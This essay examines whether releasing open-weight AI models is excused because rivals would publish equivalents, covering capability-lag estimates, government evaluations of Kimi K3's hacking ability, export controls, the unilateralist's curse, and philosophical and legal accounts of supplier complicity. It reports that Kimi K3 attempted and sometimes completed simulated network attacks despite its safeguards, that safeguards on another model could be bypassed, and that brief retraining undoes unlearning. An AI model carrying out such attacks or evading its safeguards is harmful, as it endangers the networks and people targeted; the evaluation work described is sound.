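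The second claim does follow from the first when a rival publishes the weights. The rival needn't be hostile to anyone, and licence terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. Theft can have the same effect if the thief posts the weights online. But an intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and terrorists are then no better off unless it leaks again.

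### How far behind are open models?

The objection became much harder to dismiss when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

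Researchers usually measure the capability lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as the open one and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an official American estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

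| Open model | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, July 2026 |
| Best open models | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report of September 2026 |
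| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days | Raschka, December 2026 |

The gap has probably narrowed. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated it at five to 22 months, depending on the task. UK AISI earlier measured a gap of six to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025. Its newer range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model four months older, but in long attacks on simulated networks it only matched one almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts the short exercises more because it has many more of them.

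Kimi K3 shows how much the lag can vary within a single model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests run before the weights came out, reports that it was well below the leading American models at hacking. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

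But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had got it inside. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The test network had no defenders and no alarms, so a real company's network might be harder to attack.

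The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for this uneven performance. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards keep dangerous abilities from imitators as well as customers. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may instead have cared more about coding.

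The lag also depends on the attacker's equipment. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, and says that although the model is open, most people who have a copy can't afford to run it. On one widely used index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best open one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A state can buy the hardware and a criminal gang might rent it. A lone attacker would have to use a weaker model or pay a company to run the large one, and that company could notice what he was doing.

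But open models can be very cheap to use. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long network attack with a recent Claude Opus model and estimated $1.19 for one with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, so if most of the danger comes from a pandemic, the table is missing the most important lag.

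### What is a delay worth?

If Greenblatt's figure for the added pandemic risk is exactly 0.1% a year, an open model that gives real help with biological weapons would cause 30,000 expected deaths for each year that attackers have it. A four-month delay would then prevent about 10,000 deaths, a 64-day delay about 5,300, and a seven-month delay about 17,500.

That estimate doesn't subtract what people lose by waiting. Greenblatt's valuation implies $1 million to $10 million per life, so 10,000 lives are worth $10 billion to $100 billion. Publishing four months earlier would be worth the risk only if users gained more than that. They would lose only part of the value of open AI during the delay, since they would still have every older open model and could pay for closed ones. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It also applies only to models that have reached the dangerous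 level. Withholding a weaker model makes its users wait just as long and prevents none of these deaths.

The objection is partly right. If attackers would have got an equivalent AI four months later anyway, then over two years a release gives them something they wouldn't otherwise have had for only a sixth of the time. In that case the release does five-sixths less harm than if nobody else had built an equivalent, but the remaining harm may still be large.

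A delay can also postpone a danger without reducing it, if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose that defences against engineered diseases take two years to build. If a government starts when the capability first appears in a closed model, and an open version follows four months later, society is exposed for 20 months instead of 24. By Greenblatt's figure, that means 50,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000. If the government starts only when the open version appears, society is still exposed for the full 24 months.

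UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed systems to prepare, and defenders-first access depends on having that time. Within four months, suppliers of synthetic DNA could start screening orders if they were willing, and people could at least begin slower work such as replacing old software or developing a vaccine. Somebody has to recognise the danger first, so developers have a good reason to publish their test results. If nobody recognises it, or if defenders can't use the closed model either, the delay achieves very little.

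The lag also recurs with each generation of models, so the defenders' advantage can last. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models that lag by 4.4 months can handle tasks a little over half as long. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. Developers may also have stronger models they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the frontier could be further ahead than these figures suggest.

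### One supplier or all of them

The time a supplier gains by withholding a model depends on what others have already published. When Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for nearly a month and scored higher on the index Raschka used (337 against 323). If that index is a fair guide to danger, Amazon's release gave attackers almost nothing new, and withholding Ergo would have achieved little, as the objection claims.

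It would be wrong about China as a whole. On 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If the Chinese government had stopped its companies from publishing anything stronger than Ergo, attackers would have been almost three months further behind. For a model at Greenblatt's dangerous level, the same extra delay would prevent about 7,000 expected deaths. If every leading developer in both countries withheld such a model, attackers might have to wait until a much smaller organisation could afford to train one.

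Withholding AI works only if everyone agrees to do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some step alone. Each member judges independently whether the step would help, and everyone sometimes misjudges. The step happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if all the others are right to hold back.

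The calculation is the same as for many independent attackers. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 40% with ten developers and 64% with 20, even though none of them is malicious or unusually careless. *Beyond the Binary* describes the same situation among real AI companies, where one can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

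Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could talk to the others first or accept the majority's view. A developer might also ask why nobody else with a similar model has published it, since the others may have seen a danger the developer missed.

Real developers' mistakes are probably less independent than this calculation assumes, because they read the same research and run similar tests. That lowers the chance of a bad release. But developers differ in what they want, and a company that earns money from wide use may publish even after judging the danger correctly. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several parties can block a release, the most pessimistic party decides, and the public may lose something that nearly all of them rightly thought safe.

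The curse makes the objection that others will build it anyway partly self-fulfilling. If ten developers each publish because they are sure another will, they are all right. Whether that excuses any of them is a separate question from how much risk each one adds.

### The order of June 2026

A government can restrict access to the models of every developer in its jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

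Fable had been available for three days. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says the order was apparently prompted by a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had told the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

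Some critics blamed the order on Anthropic's own warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. This difference is weak evidence that the warnings caused the order, especially since ChinaTalk reports a more specific trigger.

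The order did deny attackers a model they couldn't replace. GLM-5.2 came out with open weights in the same month, but neither it nor Kimi K3 matched the best American models at hacking. If the extra safeguards closed the gaps that Jassy reported, those 19 days were useful. But the order also cut off allies, as well as every American customer for as long as Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign ones. At the G7 summit, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies too. A foreign hospital that has lost its AI once has a good reason to choose a Chinese model it can download.

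Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A hosted model is one such chokepoint in at least one sense, because its developer can switch it off within hours.

### Chips, distillation and bans

Amodei would put the main controls earlier, on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China needs to train leading models. He considers this the most direct way to stop an authoritarian state from overtaking the United States. The controls should also help limit misuse, because Chinese companies can't publish models they can't yet train. But he says smuggling is rampant, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by the export controls.

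People draw opposite conclusions from Kimi K3. The International Center for Law & Economics wants policymakers to abandon export controls that fail and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps America ahead. Supporters of the controls can answer that leaks explain how close Moonshot came, and that it is still behind. To settle this, we would need to know what Moonshot could have built with all the chips it wanted, or with none of the restricted ones.

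Action against distillation would test the objection more directly. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not ahead of them. If he is right, rivals "would have it anyway" partly because American companies sell them the answers they train on. A closed developer could lengthen the lag by detecting these customers and closing their accounts, without asking any other developer to hold back. Nobody has measured how much this would lengthen it, and a careful distiller can spread its requests over many ordinary-looking accounts.

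Bans on Chinese open models are much harder to justify as a defence against attackers. Lawfare reported in September on efforts to make companies liable for hosting such models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei had pointed out that such a law would not stop terrorists. A lone attacker needs somebody else's computers to run the largest models, so a ban might inconvenience him, but only until he found a host in another country. The harm to everyone else would be large. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that connects developers to AI models.

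Chinese export controls would be more effective, because they would stop the weights before anyone abroad had a copy. The Lawfare article on denial also rejects the belief that it's too risky for America to regulate AI because China won't. Beijing's proposal is some evidence for the article's position, though China may want the controls for commercial or military reasons unrelated to terrorists.

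### Testing before release

Mandatory testing would apply to the capabilities that matter, whichever country a model came from. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says they should still be subject to the rules that reduce AI risks. Testing could also avoid the unilateralist's curse, since one shared assessment would replace the separate judgements of ten or 20 developers. This would work only for developers in participating countries, which is why Amodei wants China to join.

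Testers would have to test an open model more strictly than a closed one. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples could undo techniques for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Leaving the material out of the original training data seemed to work better. A useful test would therefore measure what an open model can do after a determined person has retrained it, not whether the published version refuses dangerous requests.

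Somebody also has to be able to act on test results. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, when Moonshot had already promised to release the weights by 27 July. They found that the model would help with cyberattacks and could sometimes carry one out alone, but neither institute had authority over a Chinese company, and Moonshot released the weights.

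## Is a supplier responsible for what someone else would have supplied?

A developer that publishes a dangerous model can argue that attackers would soon have downloaded one just as good from somebody else. If so, the release adds little harm. The developer may still have done wrong, because people also blame one another for taking part in harms that would have happened anyway. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century, often using weapons as an example, and American courts have had to decide which suppliers are responsible for what their customers do.

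### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a man who has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

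Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results overall, implies that George should accept, because his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams doubted this answer, and he objected even more to how easily utilitarians reach it. On their view, George is as responsible for the research he fails to prevent as for the research he does himself, an idea Williams called negative responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. If George must give up his convictions whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best results, those convictions hardly guide his life.

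A utilitarian can reply that George is protecting his own conscience while other people bear the harm. If the rival's harder work means an army gets a new nerve gas a year sooner, the victims of the gas gain nothing from George's integrity. But Williams didn't claim that integrity outweighs every harm. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He denied only that this was obvious. On that view, George has a real reason to refuse the job, but it could be outweighed if enough lives depended on his taking it.

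The utilitarian wants George to take the laboratory job because he would do the work more slowly than his rival. That argument doesn't apply to an arms dealer who sells the same rifles his competitor would have sold. An AI developer that builds advanced systems because a less careful company would otherwise lead is using the utilitarian's argument about George, while one that publishes weights because a rival is about to publish equally dangerous ones is reasoning like the dealer.

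### Glover's bandits

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act hardly matters. He thought anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences would find it very difficult to dispute. He had a better answer to a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to count.

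Glover's example, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) discusses, is a raid on a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If each of 100 bandits steals one villager's lunch, each bandit clearly does harm. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's act as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero, and called this the Principle of Divisibility. Here each bandit's fraction is 100 beans, or one lunch, the same as in the first case.

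Dividing a total harm or benefit among the contributors gives the wrong answer when some of them are unnecessary. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines 100 trapped miners who can be rescued if any four people stand on a platform. Four others are ready to do it. If I join them, my share of the rescue is 20 lives, and if I go elsewhere, I can save ten people alone. If I choose the larger share, I join them, and ten people die whom I could have saved. Glover could answer that he meant his principle for harms that accumulate, as stolen beans do. That answers Parfit's example, but not the arms dealer who says someone else would have supplied the guns, because the villagers lose just as many beans if another bandit is ready to replace each one who stays at home.

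In discussing the replacement argument, Glover considered a line from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a decent person may have to watch a lie enter the world but need not let it enter through him. As a strict rule, this has the same problem as George's refusal, because it would forbid a small wrong that prevented a much larger one. The principle is easier to accept as a tie-breaker, where it gives a person a reason not to sell the rifles if the same people will die whoever sells them.

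### Parfit's two killers

Parfit tried to explain why a person can act wrongly without making any difference. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we look only at what each act changes, neither shooter harmed anybody, which is absurd. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

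The solution needs a rule for who belongs to the set, or the set would include everyone alive. Parfit proposed counting only the smallest group whose members could have kept the victim from harm by all acting differently. This gives the right answer for the two killers. But a terrorist might buy a rifle from one of two equally willing dealers. Nobody would have died if the terrorist alone had acted differently, so he is the smallest group by himself. The test therefore completely excuses the dealer who sold him the rifle, whom the other dealer would have replaced.

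Parfit himself gave up the approach. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, notes that he later admitted his principles left out the acts he wanted them to cover. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Parfit also argued, more usefully for suppliers, that someone who has done the best he could alone may still have failed if he could have persuaded a group to do something better. This still holds after his change of mind, because persuading people does make a difference. A developer that says "others would release it" therefore has a reason to ask the others to hold back too. If it also lobbies against rules that would bind them all, it helps preserve the situation it cites as an excuse.

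### Kagan and Nefsky on making no difference

People who think their act changes nothing have often overlooked a small chance that it changes a lot, according to Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect, but every 25th one triggers an order, and 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so he should expect to cause the suffering of one. More generally, suppose n people act, and their acts together do harm B and good g. The expected value of each act is then

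(g − B)/n,

which is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total good.

This applies best to people who make small contributions to AI, such as a donor or a researcher who publishes one of hundreds of papers on making models more capable. Most of the papers may not matter, but one might supply the missing step, and nobody knows beforehand which one.

Julia Nefsky of the University of Toronto objected that some harms have no threshold, like the 25th chicken, at which one more act makes a difference. In a case she adapts from Parfit, 1,000 torturers each turn a dial by one notch, too little for the victim to feel, and together they put him in agony. Kagan denies that such a case is possible, because the victim says he is in no pain at the first setting and in pain at the last. The victim's answer must change somewhere, so at least one notch makes a difference he can perceive.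 Nefsky answers that the boundary of pain may be so vague that no single notch crosses it. Kagan's side says this leads to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so even a single grain would be a heap. Nefsky replies that the paradox is a problem for everybody and doesn't refute her, according to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023).

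Neither of them clearly wins. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, but also that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind. However, the victim may not be able to perceive that threshold, and Kagan's argument requires that they can, at least where the only harm is pain.

Venkatesh thinks the debate over tiny effects doesn't address cases like George's, where his work would have a large effect but someone else's would have the same one. If someone else would certainly take the job, George doesn't make the research any more likely by accepting it, so the expected harm of accepting is zero. Kagan accepts the equivalent result for buying chickens. If reliable informants tell you that 66 other people will buy a chicken today, yours will be the 67th and can't trigger an order, so he thinks the consequences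 give you no reason not to buy it.

Real suppliers seldom have such informants. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model at the same time, and that having one such model in circulation will lead to 1,000 deaths. The developer's release still adds 50 expected deaths, because there is a 5% chance that attackers would otherwise have had no such model. If the rival's model would have come out four months later, the developer is also responsible for the harm attackers do with its model in those four months.

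Some people will still want to condemn a supplier who is certain that someone else would have supplied the same thing. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks it is hard to justify this by appealing to participation alone. She considers thousands of people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart to relieve men in painful thirst. If one more pint is useless, it makes little sense to tell someone to add it as "his part" of the rescue. If the point is only to express solidarity, he could hold up a banner and keep the water. She argues that a contribution can help bring about a result without making the difference between one outcome and another. On this view, an early paper on a dangerous technique might help attackers even if no single paper was decisive, but putting a thousandth copy of the same weights on another website probably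 wouldn't.

But Nefsky asks what reason people have to prevent a future harm, and blame for a past harm may work differently. The two killers still deserve blame, even if neither could have saved the victim by not shooting.

### The arms dealer who says others would sell

Governments use the replacement argument to defend arms sales. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, President Trump said that if the United States cancelled its sales, Saudi Arabia would buy from Russia or China. That prediction was itself open to challenge, because an air force that flies American aircraft needs American spare parts and maintenance, so it can't change suppliers quickly.

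Philosophers have written less about selling weapons than about using them. *Weapons, Security, and Oppression* (2015), by the political theorist James Christensen, discusses sales to governments that may use the same weapons to protect their people and to oppress them. A seller can argue that the buyer has a right to defend itself, which is a much better argument than that others would sell. But it justifies selling only the weapons that defence requires. Air-defence missiles are of little use against demonstrators, while armoured cars and surveillance equipment can be used for both defence and oppression.

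James Pattison, in *The Ethics of Arming Rebels* (2015), concludes that supplying rebels is usually wrong and only exceptionally permissible. Even if the rebels' cause is just, the supplier can't be confident about how they will use the weapons or who will have them later. Some arms have been diverted to Islamic State, for example. His exceptions leave room for the objection that refusing also has victims, since a government may massacre people whom nobody helped to defend themselves. His argument bears on handing over a model's weights, because even a well-intentioned recipient may lose the weights to someone else.

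The dealer might admit all this and insist that he changed nothing. Katz, writing about shoppers who buy from companies that do wrong, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm even when the harm would have happened without it. The same is true of a sale. If a militia kills villagers with rifles that one dealer supplied, his rifles killed them, even if a competitor would have supplied the militia had he refused. The victims' families therefore have good reason to demand an answer from him rather than the competitor. But his contribution to the deaths doesn't show how many lives he could have saved by refusing, and he might have saved none.

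The chance that someone else would have made a sale also matters less to whether the sale is justified than the dealer assumes. If a competitor would have sold the same weapons, that sale would have brought the same benefits too. Suppose a sale does 100 units of harm and 60 of good, and there is a 90% chance that someone else would have made it. The dealer then adds an expected ten units of harm and six of good. The net harm falls from 40 units to four, but the sale is still harmful on balance. The dealer's profit is the one benefit that doesn't shrink, and most of that is money his competitor would have earned.

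Supplying something can reduce harm overall if the substitute would be worse, as George's rival would be. A developer could fairly argue that its open model keeps people from using one with weaker safeguards, but it would have to show that this happens and that attackers can't easily remove the better safeguards.

### Intending harm, foreseeing it and risking it

So far the argument has been about effects, but people also judge a supplier by his state of mind. He intends a harm if it is his aim or his means to something else. He foresees it if he expects it without wanting it. He risks it if he knows only that it might happen. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used in writing their criminal laws, similarly grades offenders by whether they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable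 risk.

A supplier who gives a capable model to a group he knows is planning a massacre may share its aim or only want the money. If he shares its aim, the availability of another supplier hardly reduces his guilt, just as a hired killer isn't excused because the client could have hired someone else. If he only wants the money, he foresees the deaths without intending them, but most people would still condemn him because he knowingly helps a particular plan to kill. Someone who cares only about consequences would have to excuse him if another supplier were certain to replace him. But a refusal forces the attacker to approach someone else, who may take longer, charge more or call the police.

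A company that publishes weights doesn't know of any such plan, but it may be nearly certain that somebody will have one. If one user in a million would use the model to do serious harm, and ten million people download it, the chance that at least one of them is such a user is more than 99.99%. We accept similar foreseeable harm when a government builds a motorway. It knows that people will die on the road, but we don't call the engineers killers if the road does enough good and they built it with reasonable care. This comparison helps the company less when people who never use the model bear much of the danger. The company's defence therefore depends on the size of the benefits and on whether it could have achieved most of them more safely, for example by removing dangerous biology from the training data. If someone else would have released a similar model anyway, the company is responsible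 for less of the harm, but it can also claim less of the good.

An engineer who joins a careful laboratory does not want a disaster and is not confident that one will happen. He takes a risk, though he may think he is reducing it. Another engineer would usually have taken the job, so the first engineer's effect depends on what he does differently from that person. If he would insist on a test that the other would skip, his taking the job could do good, as George's might.

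The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose work Nefsky discusses, gives the example of two friends on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The first friend did nothing wrong, but because it was their picnic, he too owes the gardener an apology and perhaps some help with the damage. An engineer might likewise owe something to the victims of his laboratory's AI without having been at fault. The comparison is limited, however, because the friend had no reason to expect ruined flowers, while some laboratories publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic. An engineer who has read those warnings needs a justification for taking the risk other than his sincerity.

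Competition can mean that even a sincere company changes little by being the only one to refuse. Venkatesh compares such cases with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which a factory owner who paid his workers properly would lose his orders to a harsher rival, and the workers would be no better off. Young proposed political action to change the conditions that all the factories work under. For AI developers, that would mean supporting common rules, though a company could still refuse the worst customers in the meantime.

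### Where American law draws the lines

The excuse that someone else would have supplied the help has long been weak in criminal law. In 1894 the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the case of a judge named Tally, who knew that his relatives were pursuing a man they meant to kill. Someone had telegraphed a warning to the victim, and Tally told the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The court held that someone whose help makes a killing easier can be an accomplice even if the killing would have happened without that help.

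Congress has gone much further on terrorism. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. The term includes training and expert advice as well as weapons and money. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, peaceful skills such as using international law to settle disputes and petitioning the United Nations. They argued that punishing this would violate their freedom of speech.

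The US Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. It held that a supporter need only know of the group's designation or its connection to terrorism, and need not intend to further any attack. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's other resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. Independent advocacy remained lawful, because the statute covers only support given to the group or in coordination with it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the activists knew or intended that their teaching would assist terrorism. On the majority's reasoning, substitution counts against the supplier rather than in its defence, because a group that gets one thing free can spend its money on another.

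The Court treated a general service very differently in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their software recommended the group's posts, and that they did too little to remove the group.

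The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires a person to take part consciously and culpably in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies had treated Islamic State like their more than a billion other users, at arm's length and largely with indifference, and the family had shown no close link between the platforms and the nightclub attack. But the Court left open the possibility that someone might be liable for selling a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that an attack was foreseeable. It cited an earlier case in which a company had mailed morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond normal practice.

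*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) arose from Mexico's suit against American gun companies. Mexico alleged that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels, failed to control those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break the laws on selling guns, and argued that the makers had done so by aiding the dealers' illegal sales.

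The Court was again unanimous and ruled against Mexico. Mexico's complaint did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, or show that the makers treated corrupt dealers differently from honest ones. The Court considered the makers' failure to police independent dealers to be indifference rather than assistance. The gun designs did not show an intention to help the cartels either, since many law-abiding customers like the same guns.

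Another federal statute, passed in 1999, draws nearly the same line for instructions on making explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Someone who distributes them to the general public commits a crime only if he intends them to be used for a federal crime of violence, but if he gives them to a particular person, it is enough that he knows that person intends to use them for one.

No court appears to have applied *Holder*, *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson* to an AI developer over an attack carried out with its model. By analogy, a company that knowingly kept an account open for a designated terrorist group would face serious legal risk under the material-support law, even if the group could have used other models. A company that publishes weights for everyone looks more like Twitter or Smith & Wesson. A victim's lawyer would probably argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon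 is one of the "dangerous wares" for which *Taamneh* left liability open. The lawyer would still have to overcome the fact that the company released the model to everyone, not to a particular customer.

The victim might do better to sue for negligence, which requires showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but not that it wanted to help an attacker. The statute that protects gun makers doesn't cover AI. The developer could still use the replacement argument to dispute causation, saying that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. The victim could reply that the attacker actually used the developer's model.
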